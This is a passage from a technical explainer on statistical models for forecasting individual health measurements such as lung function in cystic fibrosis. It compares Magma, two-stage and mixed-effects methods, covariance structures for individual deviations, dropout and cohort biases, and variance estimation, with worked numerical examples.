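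Visit times can differ between individuals. Someone without a reading at a given age adds zero precision there, but the covariance matrix K links neighbouring ages, so readings at 19 and 21 help to estimate the mean curve at 20.

Magma forecasts a new individual from a prior with mean m̂₀ and covariance K̂ + Ψ, which it updates with the individual's readings. The forecast variance therefore includes the uncertainty about the mean curve at each age. In the example, the forecast variance for a new patient with no readings is 157.5 at the age with 20 training patients and 223 at the age with two. The two-stage factor of 1.05 would give 157.5 at both ages.

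### The alternating algorithm

The formulas for K̂ and m̂₀ require the amplitudes, length-scales and noise variances in K and Ψᵢ, which the forecaster doesn't know either. If the mean curve were known, individuals would be independent and each could be fitted separately. But it is unknown, and all the individuals share it, so their likelihoods don't separate. Magma deals with this by using an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

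- The E step takes the current parameters as correct and computes m̂₀ and K̂.
- The M step takes m̂₀ and K̂ as fixed and chooses new parameters. For individual i, it maximises the normal log-likelihood of the readings around m̂₀, minus half the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of K̂Ψᵢ⁻¹.

The two-stage method leaves out the trace term. The five patients whose levels run from 60 to 80 illustrate its effect when the prior for the mean is flat. The M step sets the variance to the average squared distance from the estimated mean, which is 50, plus the uncertainty of that mean. If the variance starts at 50, the uncertainty of the mean is 50/5 = 10, so the new variance is 60. The uncertainty is then 12 and the next variance is 62, followed by 62.4 and 62.48. The algorithm converges to 62.5, the unbiased estimate.

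Leroy and colleagues stop the algorithm when the log-likelihood changes by less than 0.01, which usually takes fewer than five iterations if all individuals share the same parameters. The algorithm can converge to a local optimum, so they recommend several short runs from different starting values.

One-stage estimation doesn't require a Gaussian process for the mean curve. For example, the mixed-effects model of Laird and Ware can be fitted in one stage with a mean curve built from splines. The important difference between one-stage and two-stage estimation is whether the fit of the deviations allows for error in the mean curve.

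### Magma's simulation

Leroy and colleagues compared the methods on 100 simulated datasets. Each had 20 training individuals with 30 readings at common times. Each method used a new individual's first 20 readings to forecast the last 10.

| | Forecast MSE | Standard deviation across datasets | MSE of the mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 18.7 | 31.4 | 1.3 |
| Two-stage method | 31.8 | 49.4 | 2.4 |
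| Gaussian process on the individual alone | 87.5 | 151.9 | |

Some datasets were much harder to forecast than others, so the averages are imprecise, with standard errors of about 3, 5 and 15. Using a shared mean curve is still clearly better than using none. Magma is probably also better than the two-stage method, but the difference between their mean curves looks too small to explain all of its advantage. Leroy and colleagues report that the B-spline fits sometimes went wrong, and differences in the estimated covariance parameters may also have contributed.

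The test favours Magma in two ways. The simulated data came from Magma's own model, with the same type of covariance function. The individual-only Gaussian process also had a prior mean of zero, so its forecasts drifted towards zero instead of towards the individual's own average. With a fairer prior mean, it would probably have done better than 87.5. Magma also beat the individual-only process on real records of swimmers, but the two-stage software could not handle their irregular race dates.

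When individuals had different observation times, Magma's forecast error rose only from 18.7 to 19.2, although the error of the mean curve rose from 1.3 to 2.9. Leroy and colleagues also tried giving each individual separate covariance parameters. This changed the forecasts little relative to the noise in the results and sometimes caused numerical problems, so they suggest shared parameters as the default.

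More training individuals improved the estimate of the mean curve but hardly improved the forecasts. Most of the forecast error comes from the new individual's own deviation from that curve, which can't be estimated from other people's records. In the example with a variance of 150 around the mean curve and a flat prior for that curve, the forecast variance for a new patient without readings is 180 with five training patients, 157.5 with 20 and 150.75 with 200. A clinic that fits a simple shared curve to a few dozen comparable patients would therefore gain little forecast accuracy by adding more. It would need more patients if the curve depended on many characteristics, or if few patients reached the ages it wanted to forecast.

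Magma takes longer to train than the two-stage method, but the ratio shrinks as the number of individuals grows. These are average times on a laptop:

| Training individuals | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma, seconds | 5.2 | 7.6 | 24.2 | 42.8 |
| Two-stage method, seconds | 1.0 | 2.1 | 10.7 | 23.1 |

The main computational constraint is the number of distinct observation times, N, because each round inverts an N × N matrix, which takes time proportional to N³. In the simulation, N never exceeded 200. The Danish cystic fibrosis registry has about 70,000 readings, and if each were taken at a different age, the matrix would have about 70,000 rows. Rounding ages to the nearest month would reduce this to about 540 for ages 5 to 50, with almost no loss of accuracy, because the disease progresses over years.

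### The other meaning of "two-stage"

Statisticians also use "two-stage" for a different kind of procedure, which fits a full model to each individual separately and then combines the fits into a population model. Such procedures keep the information about how uncertain each individual's coefficients are, so they can closely approximate or even reproduce a one-stage fit. Shi and colleagues' method also begins with individual fits, but it passes on only the coefficients, without their uncertainty.

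Researchers use the two-stage approach mainly because the one-stage fit is too slow. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling of Longitudinal Glaucomatous Visual Fields using a Two-Stage Approach* (Bryan, Eilers and colleagues, 2015) analyzes 247,520 measurements of light sensitivity from 138 patients with glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The full model had 45,005 parameters, including separate levels and slopes for patients, eyes, halves of the visual field and single locations. Standard software ran short of memory and did not converge in a realistic time, but fitting one patient at a time was feasible.

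Hooten, Buderman and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Animal Movement Models for Population-Level Inference*, explain how to combine the individual fits exactly. The first stage uses a temporary prior to draw many plausible parameter values for each individual, and it can run in parallel across individuals. The second stage picks one of an individual's draws at random as a possible replacement for the current value. If the temporary prior is flat, the probability of accepting the draw is its density under the population distribution divided by the current value's density, capped at 1. Suppose slopes in the population are normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a variance of 1. The ratio for a move from −2 to −5 is exp(−4.5), so the algorithm accepts it about 1% of the time. Repeating this step while updating the population distribution shrinks the individual estimates by the right amount,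 without returning to the raw data.

The second stage can only use values drawn in the first, so the first stage must produce many draws. Bryan and colleagues kept 5,000 per patient. In limited simulations, they found that one-stage and two-stage results were similar when the variances were the same for all individuals.

A faster version summarises each individual by an estimate and its covariance matrix, then fits a mixed-effects model to the summaries, as in a meta-analysis. *Greater Than the Sum of its Parts* (Johnson, Brost and Hooten, 2021) reports that this works well when each individual's log-likelihood is close to a quadratic function of the parameters, which is usually true for large records and can be true for smaller ones. For straight lines with normal noise of known variance, the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, and the slope weight A/(A + v) is an example of combining summaries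 in this way.

The approximation can fail when an individual's data contain little information about a parameter. A patient with one reading, like some of the British adults in Palma and colleagues' study, has no slope estimate. Leaving such patients out would discard their information about levels, and could bias the population curve if they differ from the rest. Johnson and colleagues instead add a temporary normal prior in the first stage and subtract its precision before the second. They applied this to data on moose browsing in 24 tree plantations, some with little or no browsing, and got results very similar to those of a one-stage fit. They still recommend the one-stage fit wherever it is feasible.

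### When the sickest patients leave the data

A well-estimated mean curve can still be misleading if the people observed at later ages differ from those observed earlier, as they do in cystic fibrosis. *Explaining the Sex Effect on Survival in Cystic Fibrosis*, a study of British registry data, found that both a lower level of lung function and a faster decline are associated with a higher risk of death. The surviving patients are therefore healthier than those who died. *Progression and mortality of patients with cystic fibrosis in China* contains an extreme case, in which the mean curve of lung function turns upward after age 30. Only a few patients had readings at those ages, and most of them had mild disease diagnosed late, so it would be a mistake to forecast from the curve that a 28-year-old will soon start to improve.

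Suppose half of all patients score 60 and half score 80, and everyone loses 4 points by the next visit. The true mean falls from 70 to 66. If the patients who scored 60 leave the study before that visit, the remaining readings average 76, and a curve through the averages rises by 6 points even though every patient got worse. A mixed-effects model can avoid this error because it compares each patient's scores across visits. It estimates the 4-point decline from those who stayed and, unless the data suggest otherwise, applies it to those who left.

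Whether this works depends on why people leave. Ségalas, Helmer and colleagues (2024), in *Functional principal component analysis as an alternative to mixed-effect models*, use the standard classification:

- Data are missing completely at random if leaving has nothing to do with the measurements, for example because the study plan omitted a test at one visit.
- Data are missing at random if leaving depends only on readings already taken. The patients at 60 are an example.
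- Data are missing not at random if leaving depends on values that nobody recorded, such as a sudden deterioration that keeps a patient from coming to the next visit.

Mixed-effects models fitted by maximum likelihood give unbiased estimates in the first two cases, provided the model is otherwise correct. Magma also maximises a likelihood, so it should too if its covariance function describes the deviations well. If that function makes deviations fade too quickly, the low readings of patients who left lose their influence too soon, and the mean curve drifts up towards the average of the patients who remained.

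Ségalas and colleagues simulated 12 years of visits with 30% or 60% of participants dropping out. They tested functional principal component analysis, which smooths everyone's readings into a mean curve and then estimates the typical shapes of deviations from it. When dropout depended on the last reading, the mean curve was slightly biased near the end of follow-up, and the bias grew with the dropout rate. The bias was larger when dropout depended on the unrecorded value. In that case, mixed-effects models also forecast the missing values less accurately than a joint model.

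A joint model describes the measurements and the time of leaving together. In the version that Ségalas and colleagues give, the risk that patient i leaves at time t is

αᵢ(t) = α₀(t) exp(γx + ηyᵢ*(t))

Here α₀(t) is a baseline risk, x is a characteristic such as sex, and yᵢ*(t) is the patient's true lung function without measurement noise. The coefficient η links the two parts. If it were −0.05 per point, a patient 10 points below another would have 1.65 times the risk of leaving. A patient's departure is then evidence that their lung function was low, which lowers the estimated mean curve at later ages. *Extended Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* (2026) is a recent tutorial on such models.

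Joint models depend on an assumed link between health and leaving, which we can't fully check because the relevant values are missing. Death is a further problem because a patient who has died has no lung function to estimate. A mean curve that continues past patients' deaths describes a population in which nobody dies, but a clinic usually wants to know a patient's score in five years if the patient is still alive. That forecast should be somewhat higher than the curve, but it should still use the decline within patients and not the rise in the survivors' average.

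Visit times can also distort the curve. If patients come to the clinic more often when they are ill, too many of the readings come from periods of illness. In *Functional principal component analysis for longitudinal observations with sampling at random*, Sang, Kong and Yang (2022) model the rate of visits and weight each reading by the inverse of that rate. A reading from a period with four times the usual visit rate gets a quarter of the usual weight.

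### When older and younger cohorts differ

A registry that covers ten or twenty years follows few people from childhood to middle age. The early part of its mean curve comes mostly from people born recently, and the late part from people born decades earlier, who grew up with worse treatment. *Lung function over the life course of paediatric and adult patients* notes that clinical advances have helped people with cystic fibrosis live longer, and that newer drugs will also change how the disease progresses.

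Suppose every patient loses 1.5 points a year, and each generation born ten years later scores 5 points higher at the same age. Today's 40-year-olds then score 40 points lower than today's 20-year-olds, with 30 points due to ageing and 10 to the difference between generations. A curve fitted to these scores falls by 2 points a year, so its forecast for a 20-year-old at age 40 is 10 points too low. Losing the sickest patients from the data pushes the curve in the opposite direction. The two errors can partly cancel, so the curve may look plausible even when both are present.

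The simplest remedy is to restrict the data. *Joint modelling of repeated measurements and time-to-event outcomes* uses only British patients born from 1980 to 1984, of whom 1,231 were alive in 1999 and 230 had died by 2010. This largely removes differences between generations, but the curve covers only the mid-teens to about age 30 and excludes anyone who died before 1999. *Flexible semiparametric joint modeling* leaves out patients over 45 because those who survive that long may have a milder form of the disease.

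Another remedy is to include birth cohort in the model, so that each generation has its own mean curve or shift up or down. Qvist and colleagues grouped Danish and British patients into cohorts of about ten years. In Shi and colleagues' method, cohort would be another column of U. But the youngest cohort has no readings at later ages, so forecasting for its members requires assuming whether their advantage will persist, grow or shrink. The model also cannot fully separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year, because any two of them determine the third.

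A few readings from the patient correct for a mean curve that is too low for their generation, but a short record does little to correct for one with the wrong slope.

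## How long an individual's deviation lasts

A forecast for one individual is the population mean curve plus a correction for that individual's deviation from it. Soon after the last visit, the correction depends mostly on how precisely the readings measure the current deviation. Further ahead, it depends on memory, meaning how long a past deviation keeps influencing the forecast.

### The forecast formula

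Suppose a patient has readings y at times t, and the clinic wants a forecast for a later time s. If the deviation is a Gaussian process, the forecast is

μ(s) + K(s, t) [K(t, t) + σ²I]⁻¹ (y − μ(t))

This is Laird and Ware's predictor with a covariance function in place of separate deviations in level and slope. K(t, t) contains the covariances between the deviations at the past visits, σ²I adds the measurement noise, and K(s, t) contains the covariances between the future deviation and each past one.

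With a single past reading, the correction simplifies to

k(s, t) / (k(t, t) + σ²) × (y − μ(t))

At the time of a reading, the individual's estimated deviation is the reading's distance from the population curve multiplied by the shrinkage weight A/(A + σ²). With the earlier values of 100 for the between-individual variance A and 50 for the noise variance σ², a reading 15 points below the curve gives an estimated deviation of −10. If the correlation between deviations is 0.8 over one quarter and shrinks by the same factor each further quarter, the covariance between deviations four quarters apart is 100 × 0.8⁴, or about 41. The correction to the forecast four quarters ahead is then 41/150 × (−15) = −4.1, and after eight quarters it is −1.7.

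The denominator stays the same, so the correction fades only because k(s, t) falls. Duan and colleagues use this to explain why extrapolation is harder than filling a gap between visits. A time within the record is always close to some reading, whereas later forecast dates are farther from every reading.

A second reading helps because it averages out some of the noise. If the patient was also 15 points below the curve one quarter earlier, the formula gives the latest gap a weight of 0.53 and the earlier one 0.25, and the estimated present deviation becomes −11.7. Without measurement noise, the latest gap would get a weight of 1 and the earlier one 0, because each value in a first-order autoregressive process is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random change. Duan and colleagues prove that, for noise-free autoregressive data, the covariance formula gives the same forecasts as the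 step-by-step rule in time-series analysis. In the example, that rule multiplies the last deviation by 0.8 for every quarter ahead.

### Deviations that fade, persist or grow

The same formula gives very different forecasts under other covariance functions. A random walk adds an independent random change at every step and has no tendency to return. Its continuous-time version is Brownian motion, which Stirrup, Babiker and colleagues (2015) define in *Fractional Brownian motion and multivariate-t models for longitudinal biomedical data* as starting at zero with a variance that grows in proportion to time. The covariance between time t and any later time s is κt, where κ is the rate at which the variance grows. Dividing this by the variance at time t, also κt, gives 1, so the forecast keeps the whole deviation at every horizon.

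With a random slope, each individual's deviation from the population trend changes by a constant amount each year. If the deviation starts at zero, its covariance between times s and t is Bst, where B is the variance of the slopes. The ratio of this covariance to the variance at time t is now s/t, which grows with the forecast horizon. For a patient who has fallen 10 points behind the population curve over five years, the model predicts a gap of 12 points after six years and 14 after seven.

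Duan and colleagues suggest adding two covariance functions when neither describes the data alone. Suppose 60 of the 100 units of between-individual variance come from permanent differences in level and 40 from an autoregressive process. The formula then attributes 6 points of the 10-point gap to the permanent part and the other 4 to the autoregressive part, which fades over time.

| Forecast of a deviation that is −10 today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
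|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 0.8 per quarter | −4.1 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| 60% permanent, 40% autoregressive | −7.6 | −6.7 | −6.0 |
| Random walk | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Random slope, five years after the start | −12 | −14 | −20 |

These figures assume that today's deviation is known exactly. All four models could therefore give the same estimate of the patient's present condition and still differ by 20 points in their forecasts of the score in five years.

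The two models also differ in how uncertainty grows. In the autoregressive example, the standard deviation of the future deviation is 9.1 points after one year and 9.9 after two, and it never exceeds the standard deviation across patients, which is 10 points. In a random walk with quarterly changes of the same size, it is 12 points after one year and 17 after two, and it keeps growing without limit.

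### Slopes that last for a while

In 1994 Taylor, Cumberland and Sy proposed a model that covers the range between a random slope, which lasts forever, and a random walk, which has no lasting slope. They applied it to counts of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that doctors monitor in people with HIV, and found no evidence that patients' slopes persisted.

Their model adds an integrated Ornstein–Uhlenbeck (IOU) process to the mixed-effects model. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time version of the autoregressive process, drifts back toward zero while random changes push it away. In the IOU model, the slope of the deviation follows this process, and the deviation is the running total of that slope. A patient can therefore decline faster than the population for a while and then return to the usual rate of decline.

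Hughes, Kenward and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing repeated measurements while accounting for derivative tracking*, give the covariance function as

k(s, t) = (τ²/2α³) [2α min(s, t) + e^(−αs) + e^(−αt) − 1 − e^(−α|s − t|)]

The parameter τ sets the size of the random changes, and α sets how quickly an unusual slope disappears. Statisticians call the persistence of individual slopes derivative tracking, and a small α means strong tracking. If a patient's slope currently differs from the population's by u points a year, the expected further change in the deviation over h years is

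u (1 − e^(−αh)) / α

For a patient who is 10 points below the curve and losing a further 2 points a year relative to it, the forecasts are:

| α, per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −12.0 | −14.0 | −20.0 |
| 0.1 | −11.9 | −13.6 | −17.9 |
| 1 | −11.3 | −11.7 | −12.0 |
| 10 | −10.2 | −10.2 | −10.2 |

*A stochastic model for the analysis of bivariate longitudinal AIDS data* (1997) describes Brownian motion and a random-effects model as limiting cases of the process. The process becomes a random slope as α approaches zero with the variance of the slopes, τ²/2α, held constant, and it becomes Brownian motion as α grows with τ²/α² held constant. A small α doesn't guarantee large individual slopes, because the process vanishes if τ also goes to zero fast enough. *On local likelihood asymptotics for Gaussian mixed-effects model with system noise*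 (2023) discusses this case. Any persistent individual slopes must then come from the random effects.

Whatever the value of α, the forecast never moves back toward the population mean curve. Only the unusual slope fades, and the individual does not regain the points already lost. The IOU process therefore suits permanent damage better than temporary illness, unless the analyst adds a component that fades.

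Whether α is small also depends on the forecast horizon. Hughes and colleagues fitted the model to simulated CD4 records of up to five years and estimated α at 0.94 per year, which they call fairly strong tracking. With this α, an individual's deviation in slope halves in about nine months, so most of it remains at the next quarterly visit but almost none after five years.

Taylor and Law (1998), in *Does the covariance structure matter in longitudinal modeling*, tested this kind of choice on forecasts of CD4 counts, using cohort data and simulations. They compared the IOU process, Brownian motion, and random effects that gave each patient a straight line or a parabola. When straight lines were wrongly assumed, the forecast intervals were too narrow and had poor coverage. Parabolas gave the best-calibrated intervals but were substantially less efficient than the other models. Taylor and Law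 preferred the IOU process because it was efficient and still worked reasonably well when its assumptions were wrong.

Cystic fibrosis researchers have also moved away from fitting a straight line to each patient. *Cystic Fibrosis Point of Personalized Detection (CFPOPD)* calls models with only random levels and slopes problematic for lung function, because a patient's scores can be related in more complex and nonlinear ways. It discusses an alternative in which correlation decays exponentially with time, the continuous version of the autoregressive model. The ivacaftor study, *Predicting lung function decline in cystic fibrosis*, instead combined a random level with integrated Brownian motion, in which the slope follows a random walk. The best forecast under that model extends the patient's latest slope indefinitely. This can help a clinic notice a rapid decline early, but for forecasts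 many years ahead it has the same weakness as a random slope.

Stirrup and colleagues propose fractional Brownian motion, which adds a parameter H between 0 and 1. Its covariance is

k(s, t) = (κ/2) (s^(2H) + t^(2H) − |s − t|^(2H))

At H = 0.5 the process is ordinary Brownian motion. Below 0.5, successive changes tend to cancel, so deviations partly return toward the mean curve. Above 0.5, successive changes tend to reinforce one another, so deviations grow. If a patient is 10 points below the curve after five years, the deviation forecast for year seven from that value alone is −7.8 points with H = 0.25 and −12.0 with H = 0.75. Adding this process substantially improved the fit to 84,856 CD4 counts from 15,164 untreated patients. The processes discussed so far assume normally distributed changes. *Gaussian quasi-likelihood analysis for non-Gaussian linear mixed-effects model with system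 noise* (2024) extends the IOU model to other distributions, which can include sudden jumps in the slope.

The assumption about how long deviations last can affect the estimated population curve as well as the individual forecasts. In the CD4 data, 65% of patients left the analysis because they started treatment, a decision that depended largely on their earlier counts. Stirrup and colleagues simulated this kind of dropout and found that models with random slopes could give a badly biased estimate of the average decline, with the size of the bias depending on the rule for starting treatment.

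### Forecasts near the data and far from it

Shi and colleagues ran a simulation that separates the contributions of the mean curve and the individual process at different forecast horizons. They generated 30 training curves over times from −4 to 4. The curves shared one shape but came in three groups with different levels, and each curve had its own smooth deviation with a standard deviation of about 0.32. They then used a new individual's readings from before time 0 to forecast the later ones. They also ran an easier test in which the missing readings were scattered at random among the observed ones.

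These are average RMSEs over 50 repetitions:

| | Filling gaps | Near forecasts, 0 to 1 | Far forecasts, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean curve and individual process | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.312 |
| Mean curve alone | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.335 |
| Individual process alone | 0.083 | 0.227 | 0.684 |

Near the data, the individual process forecasts better than the mean curve, and combining the two gives 42% less error than the individual process alone. Far from the data, the individual process has twice the error of the mean curve, and the combination is only 7% better than the mean curve alone.

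The covariance function explains most of this. Its length-scale was 1, so the correlation between deviations two units apart is 0.14, and at three units it is almost zero. By the later part of the forecast period, the readings contain almost no information about the individual's deviation. The combined model's error, 0.312, is then about the same as the standard deviation of the deviations. The individual process alone does much worse because its forecast returns to a constant instead of to the shared curve.

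Shi and colleagues also tested forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead, updating them as new readings arrived. With 50 readings per curve, six steps cover about one length-scale.

| Average RMSE | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean curve and individual process | 0.079 | 0.123 | 0.217 |
| Mean curve alone | 0.301 | 0.310 | 0.324 |
| Individual process alone | 0.149 | 0.438 | 0.599 |

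The individual process has half the error of the mean curve at one step ahead, but its error is larger at three steps. At six steps, its forecasts are practically uncorrelated with the actual values (r = 0.002). The mean curve's error hardly grows with the horizon, because the curve doesn't use recent readings.

Forecasting was easier in the simulation than it would be in real populations, because the data came from the combined model itself and the forecaster knew each individual's group. In the standing-up data, a poorly fitting mean curve made the forecasts for the tall, thin woman worse. The advantage in the tables is therefore larger than we should expect in real populations, but it should change with the forecast horizon in the same way for any process whose correlations fade.

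A forecaster should compare the forecast horizon with how long an individual's deviation lasts. With a correlation of 0.8 per quarter, half of a deviation is gone after about three quarters, so a two-year forecast depends mainly on the population curve. With a correlation of 0.8 per year, about half remains after three years, and a two-year forecast keeps 64% of the deviation. If differences in level are permanent, the individual's record stays relevant at any horizon.

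### A smooth population curve and a rough individual one

Duan and colleagues built their cystic fibrosis model around the difference between slow shared change and faster individual change. Each reading is the sum of four parts:

yᵢ(t) = μ(t) + γᵢ + ψᵢ(t) + εᵢ(t)

The population mean curve μ(t) is a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential covariance, which produces smooth curves. The constant γᵢ moves that curve up or down for patient i. The individual process ψᵢ(t) has an autoregressive covariance, which produces jagged paths, and εᵢ(t) is the measurement noise. All patients have the same autocorrelation, but the size of their individual fluctuations can differ. Duan and colleagues estimate all the parts in one stage.

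The model also uses pulmonary exacerbations, which are periods when infection or inflammation temporarily makes the lungs worse. In each quarter, the log-odds of an exacerbation are the sum of a shared baseline, a constant for the patient, and φψᵢ(t). The estimate of φ was −0.11, so a patient who is temporarily 10 points below their usual course has about three times the odds of an exacerbation (1.1 higher in log-odds). An exacerbation is therefore also evidence that the patient's lung function is low.

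Duan and colleagues argue that removing the shared trend lengthens the individual process's memory. They illustrate this with 50 simulated individuals, hiding the second half of one record. When they fitted an autoregressive process to that record alone, the autocorrelation was close to zero, and the forecast dropped almost immediately to a constant. After they subtracted the estimated population curve, the autocorrelation had a magnitude of 0.8, and the forecast followed the individual much more closely.

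For example, suppose the population curve is 90, 80, 70 and 60 at four visits, and a patient scores 80, 70, 60 and 50. The patient's gaps from their own average of 65 are +15, +5, −5 and −15. The gap reverses between the first visit and the last, and the estimated correlation between neighbouring visits is only 0.25. These gaps reflect only the decline that the patient shares with the population. The patient's gap from the population curve is −10 at every visit, so the disadvantage is completely persistent.

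This doesn't happen in every dataset. When a patient declines smoothly over many closely spaced visits, their deviations from their own average are nearly equal at neighbouring visits, so a trend left in the data looks like long memory. Removing the trend then shortens the estimate. In both cases, the autocorrelation describes the individual's own deviation only after the shared trend is removed.

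The sign of the autocorrelation is also a problem. Duan and colleagues report it as a number between −1 and 0 and describe the resulting paths as resembling a random walk, but a negative autocorrelation makes the deviation change sign at every step. With their cystic fibrosis estimate of −0.82, a deviation of −10 would become +8.2 in the next quarter, then −6.7, then +5.5. With +0.82, it would shrink steadily to −8.2, −6.7 and −5.5, which fits the idea of individual memory much better. The minus sign could be a slip in notation, although they say elsewhere that the process with a negative value oscillates around the mean. If the estimation allowed only negative values, that would be another reason for the near-zero estimate before they removed the trend, because a smooth trend makes neighbouring readings similar, which pushes the autocorrelation towards positive values.

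If the autocorrelation of 0.82 per quarter is read as positive, 45% of a deviation remains after one year. That is much less persistent than the Danish scores, which had a correlation of about 0.79 over one year (the square root of 63%). The two figures are compatible because the constant γᵢ already accounts for the lasting difference between patients, so the autocorrelation describes only the remaining fluctuations. An estimate of persistence from one model therefore can't be used unchanged in another that divides the deviation differently.

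The forecasting test used each patient's best lung score in each quarter, with 818 observations from 38 patients, and hid the later half of the record for 19 of them. Adding the individual process reduced the RMSE from 10.63 to 8.47 and the median absolute error from 8.66 to 6.43, so the improvement did not come only from a few large misses. The model's forecasts had an average standard deviation of 5.46, well below the RMSE. That value would be about right if it measures uncertainty only about the patient's underlying curve, because measurement noise of roughly 6 points would account for the rest of the error.

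The records averaged about 21 quarters, so the hidden half of each lasted around 11. A deviation shrinks to 0.82 of its size each quarter, so only 11% of it remains after 11 quarters. The individual process probably improved the forecasts most in the first year or so, but Duan and colleagues don't report the errors by forecast horizon.

They also did not test an individual-only model on these patients. The comparison therefore shows that an individual process improved on the population curve, but it does not measure how much the population curve improved on the individual's own record. Evidence for that improvement comes from their simulated example and from other studies. The patients were also not a random sample, since all had experienced both an exacerbation and a decline in lung function.

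Duan and colleagues published a later version of the model in 2018. In a summary for Cystic Fibrosis Research News, they reported that its forecasts were more accurate than those from modelling lung function and exacerbations separately. They had again used only a small part of the American registry because of computing limits, and were working on a faster version.

### Passing shocks and lasting losses

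The choice between a random walk and an autoregressive model matters most when a patient's latest reading is unusual. Suppose a score drops by 10 points. If the cause is an infection that clears up, the random walk predicts a deviation of −10 two years later, which is 10 points too low. If the cause is permanent scarring, the random walk is right, and the autoregressive model's prediction of −1.7 is 8.3 points too high.

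If half of such drops are permanent and half pass completely, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, without more information, is a deviation of −5. Its squared error is 25 in both cases, compared with an average of 50 for always predicting −10 or always predicting 0. A record of an exacerbation, or another reading a few months later, could help the clinic tell a permanent drop from a temporary one.

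One short record contains little evidence about whether a deviation persists or fades. Three quarters after a drop of 10 points, the random walk predicts a deviation of −10 and the autoregressive model predicts −5.1. The difference of 4.9 points is smaller than the usual scatter of a single reading, 6.3 points. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how quickly deviations fade from many patients together, as Duan and colleagues do by giving everyone the same autocorrelation. In simulations with 50 individuals and 25 regular readings each, their model recovered the autocorrelation accurately. Clinical records are often much shorter. The median patient in Stirrup and colleagues' data had four CD4 counts, and the median interval between counts was 112 days.

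Adding more patients doesn't help distinguish a permanent deviation from one that fades if none of them is followed for long enough. In the Danish data, a baseline score explains 63% of the variability in scores after one year, 40% after three and about 30% after five. If these figures are treated as squared correlations, two different models reproduce the first two. In one, 11% of the variance is noise and the rest comes from a deviation that keeps 89% of its size each year. In the other, 45% of the variance is permanent, 47% comes from a deviation that keeps 73% of its size each year, and 8% is noise. After five years, the first model gives 25% and the second gives 30%, which is closer to the data, but a study that ended after three years could not have distinguished the two models.

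For a patient whose baseline reading is 20 points below the population curve, the fading-only model predicts a reading about 3 points below the curve after fifteen years, while the model with a permanent part predicts one about 9 points below.

A close fit to the existing readings can also be misleading. Hughes and colleagues simulated 15,526 CD4 counts from 1,000 patients, using a model with Brownian motion and individual curves, and compared six models by how closely their fitted values matched the same counts:

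| Model for the individual's deviation | Mean squared difference from the readings |
|---|---|
| Random level only | 0.187 |
| Random level and curve | 0.073 |
| Random level and IOU process | 0.060 |
| Random level and curve, with IOU process | 0.049 |
| Random level and curve, with Brownian motion (used to simulate the data) | 0.046 |
| Random level and Brownian motion | 0.038 |

Hughes and colleagues take the result as support for earlier findings that a random level plus an IOU process or Brownian motion is enough for prediction. But the last model matched the readings more closely than the model that had generated them. It probably did so by treating some measurement noise as real change in the patient, and a random walk then carries that noise into every forecast. Hiding the later readings, as Taylor and Law did, would expose this error, provided the hidden period is as long as the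 period the clinic needs to forecast.

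## Setting the degree of pooling from the data

The shrinkage weight depends on the between-individual variance and the measurement noise, and a forecast further ahead also depends on the memory. Most of the examples so far took these values as given. A clinic has to estimate them from its patients' records, and with few patients the estimates can be badly wrong.

### Marginal and restricted likelihood

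Two readings taken from one patient a few days apart differ mainly because of measurement noise. The averages of two patients differ because of noise and because the patients truly differ. The memory shows in how quickly one patient's readings become less alike as the time between them grows. The marginal likelihood combines all these comparisons. In the notation of Laird and Ware's model, its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

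−½ Σ [log|Vᵢ| + (yᵢ − Xᵢα)ᵀVᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − Xᵢα)]

The covariance matrix Vᵢ contains the noise, the between-individual variance and the memory. The second term becomes large if these make Vᵢ too small for the observed gaps, and the first term becomes large if they make it too large. The likelihood is called "marginal" because it averages over all values of the individual deviations.

Maximum likelihood treats the estimated population curve as exact, so it tends to underestimate the variances, as in the earlier example of five patients. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this by subtracting ½ log|Σ XᵢᵀVᵢ⁻¹Xᵢ| from the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to averaging the likelihood over all values of the population parameters α with a flat prior.

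Empirical Bayes puts the estimated variances into the forecast formula as if they were exact. This method is fast, and Magma uses it. But Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* that empirical Bayes understates the uncertainty. Full Bayes puts a prior on the variances and averages the forecasts over all their plausible values, usually by simulation.

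### When the estimated variance is zero

Suppose a clinic has five patients with five yearly readings each. As in the earlier example, each fitted slope has a sampling variance of 5, and the true slopes have a variance of 1 across patients. The fitted slopes are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 points a year.

The sample variance of these slopes is 2.5, but noise alone should produce a variance of about 5. The implied between-individual variance is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, which is impossible, so the likelihood is highest at the nearest permitted value, zero. The shrinkage weight is then also zero, so the clinic's partial-pooling model gives all five patients a forecast slope of −2, just as complete pooling would.

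With these variances, REML gives a zero estimate in about 50% of samples of five patients, 33% of samples of 20 and 12% of samples of 100. The problem becomes rare only with several hundred patients.

A variance estimate of zero is weak evidence that patients decline at the same rate. In the example, the likelihood at the true variance of 1 is 82% of the likelihood at zero, and even at a variance of 4 it is 48%. The data do set an upper limit, since the likelihood at a variance of 25 is only 6% of that at zero.

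For the average patient, a zero estimate of the variance in slopes adds little error. Complete pooling has an expected squared error of 1 in the slope, compared with 0.83 for the best weight. But the model then gives every patient the same rate of decline, although true five-year changes have a standard deviation of 5 points. Its intervals are too narrow, and it can't be used to identify the patients who are getting worse fastest. For levels, a zero estimate is rarer but increases the error much more. With three readings per patient and a true variance of 100, it occurs in about 3% of samples of five patients and raises the expected squared error from 14.3 to 100.

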